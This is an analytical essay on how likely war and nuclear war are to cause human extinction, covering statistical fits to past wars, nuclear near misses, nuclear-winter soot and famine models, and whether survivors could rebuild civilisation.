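*How bad could a war get?*, an essay by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, cites Braumoeller's estimate that any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion deaths. Clauset's figures give almost exactly the same probability once one includes the smaller wars that fall outside the tail. Both men fitted the same kind of curve to the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

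The answer is very sensitive to α:

| Value of α | Chance that a war in the tail reaches 8 billion battle deaths |
|---|---|
| 1.45 (Hjort, wars before 1965) | 1 in 540 |
| 1.53 (Clauset, all 51 wars) | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1.60 (Clauset, one standard error higher) | 1 in 4,300 |
| 1.93 (Hjort, wars since 1965) | 1 in 410,000 |

Even if everyone agreed on α, the result would not be a reliable estimate of extinction risk, because the data cover only battle deaths. For battle deaths to reach 8 billion, everyone on Earth, including infants, would have to die as a soldier. Extinction depends on deaths of all kinds, and the ratio of total deaths to battle deaths varies from war to war. For the Second World War, Correlates of War counts 16.6 million battle deaths, while the middle estimate of all deaths is 73 million. In a nuclear war, civilians might make up almost all of the dead.

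No recorded war is also anywhere near the end of the tail. Eight billion deaths would be about 480 times the battle deaths of the largest war on record, and curves that look alike across the observed wars can differ enormously at that size. Clare and Martin cite earlier work by Clauset and two colleagues, who tried several other distributions on the same wars and found no reason to prefer the power law.

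Grilo shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. He fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly combatant deaths as a share of world population. The power law gave a 0.012% chance of extinction by war per year, or about 1 in 8,000. The median across all 111 was about 1 in 16 trillion, roughly two billion times smaller. Clare replied that his own earlier estimates had been too high, but that Grilo's was too low to believe given that there are more than 12,000 warheads and several conflicts involving nuclear-armed states. Grilo answered that he meant the figure as a starting point based on history, not as his best guess.

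Clare has the stronger argument. Grilo took his 111 distributions from a software library to avoid choosing them himself, but the median across them depends on which distributions the library happens to contain, so it is little evidence about war. Still, the exchange shows that we cannot tell from the historical record whether the risk is worth worrying about or almost nonexistent.

A further problem is that the human population is finite. A pure power law has no upper limit, so of the probability that Clauset's curve puts on 8 billion deaths or more, about 30% falls above 80 billion, which is impossible. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale before they fit a curve. If H is the world population and L the smallest war they consider, they replace the number of deaths Y with

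Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

Z is almost the same as Y for small wars. A war that kills 1% of humanity stays at about 1%, but one that kills half becomes 69%, one that kills 99% becomes 460%, and one that kills everyone becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy-tailed curve to Z, which has no upper limit, and then convert the results back into deaths.

The uncorrected curve implied an infinite average death toll, which would make the destruction of humanity only a matter of time. The corrected average is finite. With past deaths scaled up to the population of 2015, it is 36.9 million for conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, about twice the historical average of 17.7 million. Past wars understate how deadly wars are on average because the worst ones are so rare that the record contains too few of them.

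The correction does not give a probability of extinction. It sets the chance that a war kills everyone to zero, and the curve just below that point depends on assumptions rather than observations. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, raised a related objection to Clare's earlier estimate. She argued that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead, whatever the curve implied.

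Finally, weapons have changed, and about a third of the wars in the data began before 1900. Clare and Martin give the example of the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, which may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, though estimates are very uncertain. Nobody could have killed that share of the world's population with the weapons of the time. Today's arsenals may make it possible, so estimates based on the older wars could understate the chance of extremely large wars. Nuclear deterrence may also have made large wars rarer, in which case those estimates would be too high.

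Clauset's own extrapolation gave a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. In *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, he warned against using such figures as predictions. The record does support the weaker conclusion that the worst war so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible.

### Eighty years without nuclear use

The simplest estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war divides the number of years in which nuclear weapons were used in war by the number of years in which they could have been. From 1945 to 2025 that is 1 in 81, or about 1.2% a year. But 1945 is an odd case because only one state had the bomb, so its enemy could not retaliate in kind.

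Leaving it out gives 80 years without nuclear use. This doesn't show that the risk is zero, but statisticians can calculate which yearly risks would make such a run surprising. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of getting through 80 years without nuclear use would be 45%. At 2% the chance would be 20%, and at 3.7% only 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a risk of 4% a year or more, but it is not enough to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, although few people think 1962 was as safe as 1992.

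Researchers look at near misses to get more out of the record. Four cases come up again and again.

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 27 October, the US Navy dropped small warning charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, wanted to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing.

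In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

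In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike, before officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the warning had not reached the radar crews.

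### From near misses to a yearly probability

A near miss gives a yearly risk only in combination with a second number, the chance that such an event ends in war:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to nuclear war

Four near misses in 80 years is one every 20 years. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk from such events is 0.5%, and if each had a 0.1% chance, it is 0.005%. Archives provide only a rough count of near misses, because governments keep some incidents secret and writers disagree about which ones qualify. Estimates of the chance that a near miss would have ended in war are mostly judgement. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

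Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba, and split it into steps. He assumed a 6% chance per year of an event that could start such a crisis, and a one-in-three chance that it would do so. He put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in the crisis at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for escalation to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century. Almost all of the spread comes from the last two steps, which nobody has observed.

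In January 2024, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1.3% a year, which is higher than Hellman's estimate partly because it covers any wartime detonation, including a single small bomb. The two estimates are compatible, but a yearly risk of "nuclear war" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the event.

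Some people conclude from the near misses that the world has survived by luck, since one officer with a different temperament might have acted differently. Others conclude that the safeguards worked, because in each case people doubted the alarm, looked for other evidence and held back. The record puts some limit on the first, more pessimistic reading. If each of the four near misses had carried a 50% risk of war, the chance of escaping all four would have been only 6%. With a 10% risk each time, it would have been 66%. So the risk is unlikely to have been 50% every time, but the record is consistent with a risk that most people would find intolerable.

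The three false alarms also came when neither side expected to be attacked that day, although relations were very bad in 1983, so officers had good reason to suspect their equipment. During a crisis like that of 1962, they might have doubted the same signal less, though nobody knows how much less. Governments have also made changes after close calls, such as the direct line Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, so the chance that a near miss ends in war may have fallen.

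### Only survivors can count

A war that killed everyone would leave no historians, so the record can only be studied in a world where no such war has happened. Suppose serious alarms occur ten times a century on average, and each has a 50% chance of causing such a war. Historians in the surviving worlds would find about five alarms per century, none of which led to such a war. They would find the same record if alarms occurred only five times a century and almost never led to war. Yet fewer than 1% of worlds in the first case would last a hundred years, compared with almost all worlds in the second. Philosophers dispute whether survivors may treat their survival as evidence that they live in the safer kind of world.

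The bias is weaker for nuclear wars that leave survivors. If the United States and the Soviet Union had fought one in 1983 and half of humanity had lived, people today would know about it and count it. Eighty years without a nuclear attack is therefore evidence about nuclear war in general, but much weaker evidence about a war that leaves nobody alive. The same bias would affect any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI based on counting incidents that people survived.

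## What computer models say about the deaths from a nuclear war

Researchers use computer models to estimate how many people a nuclear winter would kill. They choose how many weapons explode, then estimate how much of each city burns, how much soot the fires produce, and how much of that soot reaches the stratosphere. From this they calculate how much temperatures and sunlight would fall, how much of the world's crops would be lost, and how many people the remaining food could support.

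The best-known estimate appeared in *Nature Food* in August 2022. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues including Alan Robock modelled five wars of increasing size between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. Rutgers summarized their work in *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*.

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
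|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

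These are the sources of the widely quoted figures of over 2 billion dead after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The model uses the 2010 population, so the 5.3 billion in the bottom row are about four-fifths of 6.7 billion people. Rutgers announced that they "would die of hunger", while Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* described them as "on the brink of death" in a worst case. The second wording is closer to what Xia's team calculated.

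### How many weapons a war would use

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the first studies of nuclear winter. They peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, according to *Extinction of the human species*, and had fallen by more than 80% by the start of 2026, when SIPRI counted 12,187. The remaining weapons could still destroy every large city on Earth.

Most of the treaties that helped to shrink nuclear arsenals are no longer in force. New START, the last to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. A United Nations conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether in 2017, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that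 essentially all of them are modernising or expanding their forces. The next American land-based missile should stay in service until about 2075.

The largest war that Xia modeled involves 4,400 warheads, more than all nine nuclear-armed states together had deployed in January 2026. The largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies proposed for future research has 2,000 warheads. Their committee assumed that a state would fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others.

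The estimate of 2 billion deaths after an India–Pakistan war is harder to defend. It requires at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. SIPRI estimated that the two countries had about 350 warheads between them in 2025, and their test explosions in 1998 were far smaller than 100 kilotons. The National Academies' scenario for a war between regional powers uses 150 warheads. By that standard, only the first two rows of the table are realistic, and in those rows between about 250 million and 900 million people go hungry. Arsenals in South Asia are growing, so the later rows could become more realistic.

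Xia's team also assumed that every weapon would hit a city. In a real war, many would hit missile silos, airfields and submarine bases, some of which are surrounded by farmland with little to burn.

### From burning cities to soot

Researchers estimate the soot from a fire by multiplying four quantities, as the National Academies explain:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

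The Hiroshima firestorm covered about 11.65 square kilometres, and a 1965 study estimated that the area held 39 kg of fuel per square metre. If all of it burned, the fire consumed about 450,000 tonnes. Owen Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado who works with Robock, and his colleagues assume that each kilogram of fuel yields 20 grams of soot. On that assumption, Hiroshima would have produced about 9,000 tonnes of soot, and a hundred such fires would produce about 0.9 million tonnes.

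That is less than a fifth of the soot in the first row of the table, although the bombs are the same size. The difference comes from the amount of fuel. Toon's group estimates 11 tonnes per person, and modern cities in South Asia are very crowded. For a hundred fires to produce 5 million tonnes of soot, each has to burn 2.5 million tonnes of fuel, the estimated amount for about 230,000 people.

Nobody has measured the fuel in whole South Asian cities, though fire engineers have surveyed individual buildings, including 35 residential ones in the Indian city of Kanpur. A study of Washington, D.C. found 3 to 38 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use. Much of a modern city is also concrete, and rubble can bury fuel and keep it from burning.

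The fires may also fail to merge. By a common rule of thumb, a firestorm needs about 40 kg of fuel per square metre, fires in half of all buildings at once, light winds, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. One careful inventory found averages of only 14 to 21 kg per square metre in American cities, although city centres hold far more. The rule is weak evidence, because 40 kg is roughly the fuel load estimated for Hiroshima. Still, Nagasaki burned without a firestorm, and the National Academies think it unlikely that every detonation would start a mass fire, although many climate studies assume this.

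Scientists have measured the fourth quantity, the soot per kilogram of fuel, though mostly in small fires. Burning forests yield about 0.5 grams and burning buildings average about 7.7. Toon's 20 grams is about 2.6 times the average for buildings. Using 7.7 grams instead would cut the soot in every row of Xia's table by about 60%.

### How high the soot rises

The height that soot reaches matters more than the amount. Wildfires worldwide emit about 2 to 4 million tonnes of soot every year, not much less than the smallest war in the table would produce. They do not cause a nuclear winter because most of that soot never reaches the stratosphere.

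As smoke rises from a fire, water vapour condenses in the plume and releases heat that drives it higher. Dark soot in the smoke can then absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher still. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 climbing far into the stratosphere this way. But nobody has measured how much soot a burning city would send up, and rain might wash much of it out of the plume as it rises.

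Many climate studies assume a starting height for the soot. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, tried to calculate it in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They took the smallest India–Pakistan war, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, and simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke before turning to the global climate. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Temperatures changed slightly and briefly, mainly around the Arctic. If that is right, most of the 255 million people in the first row would not starve from the cooling, though the explosions would still kill tens of millions.

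Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built suburb of Atlanta, with too little to burn, and had run the fire for less than an hour. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 peaked two to three hours after the bombing. They also complained that outsiders could not easily get the data and code to check the work. Reisner's team answered with a simulation that used about 726 kg of fuel per square metre, several times the estimates for Hamburg, and reported that little soot reached the stratosphere even then.

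Some arithmetic with the National Academies' figures supports the complaint about the first Los Alamos simulation. To get a worst case, Reisner's team assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot, or about 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. Their hundred fires still produced only 3.7 million tonnes of soot. That implies about 37,000 tonnes of fuel per city, less than a tenth of the estimate for Hiroshima, and a fire with so little fuel would drive a much weaker plume. But the worst-case assumption also helps the Los Alamos side, because with measured soot yields the same fires would have had no detectable effect on the climate.

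Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same hundred-weapon war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). In their simulations, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This is probably the most useful result in the dispute, because it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how much fuel cities contain, which researchers could measure.

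Ross sees a political pattern in the research. He says university scientists have found severe cooling since the 1980s, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have played it down. Their employers, he argues, benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would undermine, because a first strike makes little sense if burning an enemy's cities would also starve the attacker. The Livermore result does not fit this pattern neatly. On the other side, Robock campaigns for a ban on nuclear weapons. These motives are a reason to check both sides' assumptions, but they are not evidence of how much soot rises from a burning city.

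The Los Alamos result also does not apply to a war between the United States and Russia, because Reisner's team modelled a hundred small weapons rather than thousands of larger ones. Larger weapons would burn much bigger areas and could more easily produce intense fires. Even if only a minority of those fires became firestorms, there might be hundreds of firestorms.

The National Academies' committee did not choose between the two sides. It found too little modelling and too little testing of the models, and called for several teams to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

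### Cooling and harvests

Estimates are more reliable for what happens once the soot is in the stratosphere. The National Academies think scientists can simulate the climate relatively robustly, and Ross notes that studies largely agree that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the whole planet. The studies' estimates for 5 million tonnes of soot include a fall of up to 1.8°C in global temperature and 8% in rain and snow. For a war between the United States and Russia, some models produce cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age. Temperatures would be lowest two or three years after the war.

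Scientists can check parts of these models against volcanic eruptions, such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which also temporarily cooled the planet. Eruptions are imperfect tests because they cool the Earth mostly with droplets that reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs sunlight and heats the stratosphere. That heating would also destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet light through.

Xia's team put the climate model's results into a crop model for maize, rice, spring wheat and soybeans, and also estimated changes in pasture and sea fishing. In the smallest war, world calorie production fell by 7% within five years. Rutgers says this would be the largest fall since United Nations records began in 1961. In the largest war, production fell by about 90% after three to four years. The worst losses were in cool countries that export food, such as Russia and the United States. Even in the war with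 27 million tonnes of soot, Canada's main food crops fell by about 96% in the second year, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions*.

Other crop modellers have got similar results. The National Academies cite a 2020 study that used several crop models and found that 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce yields of major crops by an average of 3% to 16%. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six amounts of soot, as ScienceAlert reported. World production fell by 7% in the smallest war and 80% in the largest. Extra ultraviolet light could cut production by another 7%, and yields could take 7 to 12 years to recover, according to ScienceBlog. Shi's team started from the same range of soot as Xia's, so the agreement is evidence about how crops would respond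 to the soot but doesn't test how much soot the fires would produce.

Researchers have not calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Staff at Penn State and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, are now growing plants in chambers to see how they cope. The models also tend to leave out other damage to farming, such as the loss of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, which would reduce harvests further even where the weather stayed tolerable. Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues calculated in 2026 that frost would reach deeper into the ground and disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. All of this could make the death toll higher than Xia's estimate.

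### From calories to deaths

Xia's team estimated starvation from the food each country would have at the end of the second year, rather than by simulating people starving. They assumed that as many people as possible would get enough to live on, about 1,900 calories a day, and that everyone else would have no food.

It is optimistic to assume that each country's food would be distributed to keep as many people alive as possible. If a country has enough food for half of its people and they all share it equally, everyone gets half of what they need to survive, and far more than half might die. Hoarding and violence could also waste food.

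The assumption that countries trade no food with each other is pessimistic, since it means a country with a surplus keeps it while its neighbours starve. Several governments did ban rice exports during the price crisis of 2007 and 2008, when the shortage was tiny by comparison, but a complete stop to trade everywhere is an extreme case.

The figures in the table already assume that people would eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. When Xia's team also counted the food that households throw away, the number of people without food in the largest war fell from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion. They assumed that farmers and governments would adapt little in other ways.

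ALLFED's researchers think preventing famine could save the most lives after a nuclear war. They propose moving hardy crops towards the tropics, growing seaweed, building simple greenhouses and producing protein from microbes in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. ALLFED's modelling suggests that, with continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation, it is physically possible to prevent many of the famine deaths and perhaps all of them. Governments would have to cooperate, and factories and ports would have to keep working, in the months after such a war, and there is little research on how likely that is.

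### How the death toll changes with the assumptions

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the soot and on the response:

deaths from famine = P − H − S/T − R

P is the population, and H is the number of people harvests can feed. S is the stock of food, measured in years of food for one person, and T is the number of bad years over which people ration it. R is the number of people substitute foods can feed.

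If P is 8 billion, H is 1.6 billion in the largest war Xia models, because farms and fisheries feed about 20% of people. For half as much soot, 75 million tonnes, linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table gives about 3.3 billion of 6.7 billion people without food, so harvests feed about half of humanity and H is 4 billion.

The other inputs are invented. Suppose stocks would feed everyone for nine months, so S is 6 billion, and governments spread them over five bad years. The stocks would then feed 1.2 billion people a year. Suppose also that substitute foods meet the needs of 30% of the original population, or 2.4 billion people.

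| Deaths from famine | 150 million tonnes of soot | 75 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Harvests only | 6.4 billion | 4.0 billion |
| With rationed stocks | 5.2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| With rationed stocks and substitute foods | 2.8 billion | 0.4 billion |

Halving the soot is a modest change. Replacing Toon's soot yield with the average for burning buildings would roughly halve it, as would using 2,000 warheads instead of 4,400 if soot is proportional to the number of weapons. The straight line probably understates the harm in the halved case, because cooling levels off as soot increases, so the first 75 million tonnes do more harm than the next 75 million. The example also excludes deaths from the explosions and assumes that food reaches the people who need it.

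A war between the United States and Russia could therefore kill anywhere from a few hundred million to more than 6 billion people, even before allowing for the possibility that most of the soot never reaches the stratosphere. In the worst case in the table, harvests would still feed 1.6 billion people, which is a long way from extinction.

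## Whether the survivors of a nuclear war could recover

People who say that a nuclear war would end the world may mean that billions would die, that civilisation would collapse, or that humanity would die out or never recover. The famine models are evidence only about the deaths, because they leave out governments, power grids, factories and anything survivors might do over the following decades. Even after the largest war Xia's team modelled, enough food would remain for more than a billion people. Far fewer researchers have studied whether those people could keep an industrial society running, or whether their descendants could rebuild one.

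### Whether civilisation would collapse

Luisa Rodriguez, in an essay funded by the Forethought Foundation, uses a demanding definition of collapse, in which nearly all of the world's critical systems must fail at once and stay down for more than six months. By critical systems she means industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. If a war destroyed these systems in North America, Europe and Russia but they kept working in Brazil and Australia, civilisation would not have collapsed by her definition.

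Suh (2023) estimated that the explosions from a Russian first strike, the largest any state could launch, would destroy at most 65,300 square kilometres, which is about 70% of the area of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban land. But cities that were not hit could also fail. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a catastrophe cut off their power and food.

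Rodriguez asked experts about a milder disaster, in which half of humanity died but the infrastructure and the climate were unharmed. Some, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on restarting civilisation, expected collapse even then. They argued that global supply chains are efficient in normal times but fragile under large shocks. Most thought that critical systems might fail in some regions but not everywhere, and Rodriguez agrees, because 4 billion people would still be alive to run them. A large nuclear war would be much harder to recover from, since it would also burn ports and refineries and ruin harvests for years. Collapse after such a war seems quite possible, but there is no good way to estimate its probability.

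### How few people would be enough

Humanity could recover from a very small number of survivors. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to last, at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but might still survive. She gives the example of the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago.

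Her nuclear scenario is worse than anything Xia's team modelled. War and its immediate effects kill 90% of humanity, leaving 800 million people with wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She expects them to fight over the remaining food, and many more to starve. The food stocks would then last those still alive between one year and about ten, a "grace period" in which they could learn to fish and farm. Cooling would be milder in much of the Southern Hemisphere, and normal farming would become possible again within a decade. She guesses that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive. Without modern technology, the Earth could support perhaps 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to 3 billion farmers on a mostly vegetarian diet.

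Radiation would add to the deaths but probably would not reach everyone. A 1983 study found that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. Rodriguez puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, and scaling the 1983 estimate down in proportion gives 7.5% of the hemisphere. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it not lethally, while Australia covers nearly 3 million.

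Her main argument for survival is that people would be scattered in many places, and every group would have to die. If there are n groups, each with the same probability p of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(everyone dies) = pⁿ

The table applies this to her 800 million survivors, on the very pessimistic assumption that every group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| How the survivors are divided | Chance that everyone dies |
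|---|---|
| 8 groups of 100 million | 92% |
| 80 groups of 10 million | 45% |
| 800 groups of 1 million | 0.03% |

The weak point of Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as an engineered disease or an unexpectedly severe winter, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation underestimates the chance of extinction if the groups share the same dangers. She worries most about a world in which all the survivors live in one small region, such as part of Australia, where a single disaster or attack could kill them all.

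Rodriguez considers extinction very unlikely in the nuclear scenario. She thinks it becomes more likely than not only when the initial disaster leaves between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive. These are rough judgements, and she calls her essay a first step. She says she spent two or three hours on whether people could still farm after such a war. Yet the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on recovery from collapse than anyone else.

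### What history can and cannot tell us

Humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years without power grids or supermarkets, through ice ages and in almost every climate. But they learned from childhood how to survive where they lived, and most people in rich countries today have never grown their own food. Rodriguez takes seriously some cases where people lacked this kind of local knowledge. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they did not know how to hunt there. Members of Burke and Wills's expedition died similarly in Australia, where conditions were much gentler.

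She answers that the survivors of a war would include many of the world's 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers, and that they would also have books. She searched a best-selling survival manual for the techniques the explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them, or close substitutes. But using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it, and a farmer's knowledge is mostly about local weather, which a nuclear winter would change. Still, a few failed expeditions are poor evidence that every group on Earth would fail.

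Large populations have also recovered from heavy losses. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and their numbers took well over a century to recover, but European civilisation did not collapse. However, the plague left fields, tools, buildings and sunlight unaffected, and most people already worked on the land. Epidemics brought by Europeans killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, by an estimate that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites. This may be the most relevant case, because the peoples survived but institutions such as the Aztec and Inca states did not. It is still a poor guide to what would happen if every industrial economy failed, since societies elsewhere kept functioning and the conquerors built states of their own.

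Islands are the most promising refuges. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) looked for island nations that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. In Xia's model, Australia's main crops and sea fishing would yield about 24% more than usual in the second year after the largest war. New Zealand exports far more food than it needs, but its farmers and hauliers rely on imported fuel and spare parts. Boyd said he and his colleagues knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe.

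Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, note that isolated communities such as Easter Island's lasted for centuries. Those islanders, however, never depended on fuel from distant refineries. Turchin and Green also warn that islands are exposed to tsunamis and to diseases that birds carry. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, consider purpose-built shelters that could function without anything from the Earth's surface, but their occupants would need to grow food and deal with waste underground.

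### Rebuilding

A few million subsistence farmers would be enough to prevent extinction, but they would not have rebuilt civilisation. Rodriguez's essay does not cover whether people might stay at that level indefinitely. Haydn Belfield's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) and Timothy Maher and Seth Baum's 2013 paper on adaptation and recovery examine what might lead survivors to extinction or recovery. Maher and Baum stress that survivors might live in small, isolated communities without trade. Each community would then have to survive and rebuild on its own, so preparations would be useful only if they worked without outside help.

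History gives more reason to expect a return to farming than a return to industry. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently after the last ice age. The Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so nobody knows whether it was likely or a fluke. It also ran on easily reached coal, and people have since burned much of it. Dartnell has argued that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

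Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists. They could take refined metal from the ruins, they would have some of the books, and they would know that engines and vaccines are possible. They would also have plenty of time, since a delay of ten thousand years would be a small part of humanity's future if the Earth remains habitable for another billion years. A collapse would be permanent only if every attempt to rebuild failed, and a shortage of coal would not obviously cause that. Recovery seems to me more likely than not, but the evidence is too thin for much confidence.

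### Grilo's six in a trillion

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly". He explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where humans live, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. He gives no probability for nuclear war. He summarises other people's work, much of which rests on expert judgement. He writes that researchers on human extinction must "fumble in the dark with what we have".

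Vasco Grilo does give a probability. He puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year between 2025 and 2050, or 1 in 170 billion. He gets there by combining two estimates. One multiplies three numbers:

1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 1.31% is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which he took from Metaculus. The 4.22% is the chance that such a war would leave the world producing too little food for everyone. He estimated this by simulating a million wars, using forecasts of how many weapons states would fire and how many would hit cities. To estimate the soot, he combined the low Los Alamos results with Toon's high ones, which differ by a factor of nearly 70. He assumed that above 84 million tonnes of soot, food would run short even if people shared it equally and ate the grain that now feeds livestock.

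The final number, one in a million, is the chance that humanity dies out if food runs short. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years.

His other estimate is the figure from past wars, about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. He combines the two with a geometric mean:

√(5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹²

An ordinary average would have been almost 50 times higher. The geometric mean averages the estimates' orders of magnitude, so a tiny estimate gets as much weight as a larger one.

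The first two numbers in the product are not extreme. Together they imply a global food shortage from nuclear war about once in 1,800 years. The result is so small almost entirely because of the one-in-a-million figure and the past wars, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Grilo's own | 1 in 170 billion |
| Leaving out past wars | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Leaving out past wars, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a food shortage kills everyone | 1 in 18 million |
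| Leaving out past wars, with a 1 in 100 chance that a food shortage kills everyone | 1 in 180,000 |

The 1 in 100 figure is invented. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the upper end of a guess by Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked with Robock, about a war that would produce 150 million tonnes of soot.

The mammal figure is hard to defend. A species that lasts a million years has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an average year, and critics of the estimate pointed out that a year of global famine is not average. Grilo replied that people have so much spare food that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary mammal. That might explain why humans are safer than other mammals in normal times, but we can't infer from it how likely any species is to survive its worst decade.

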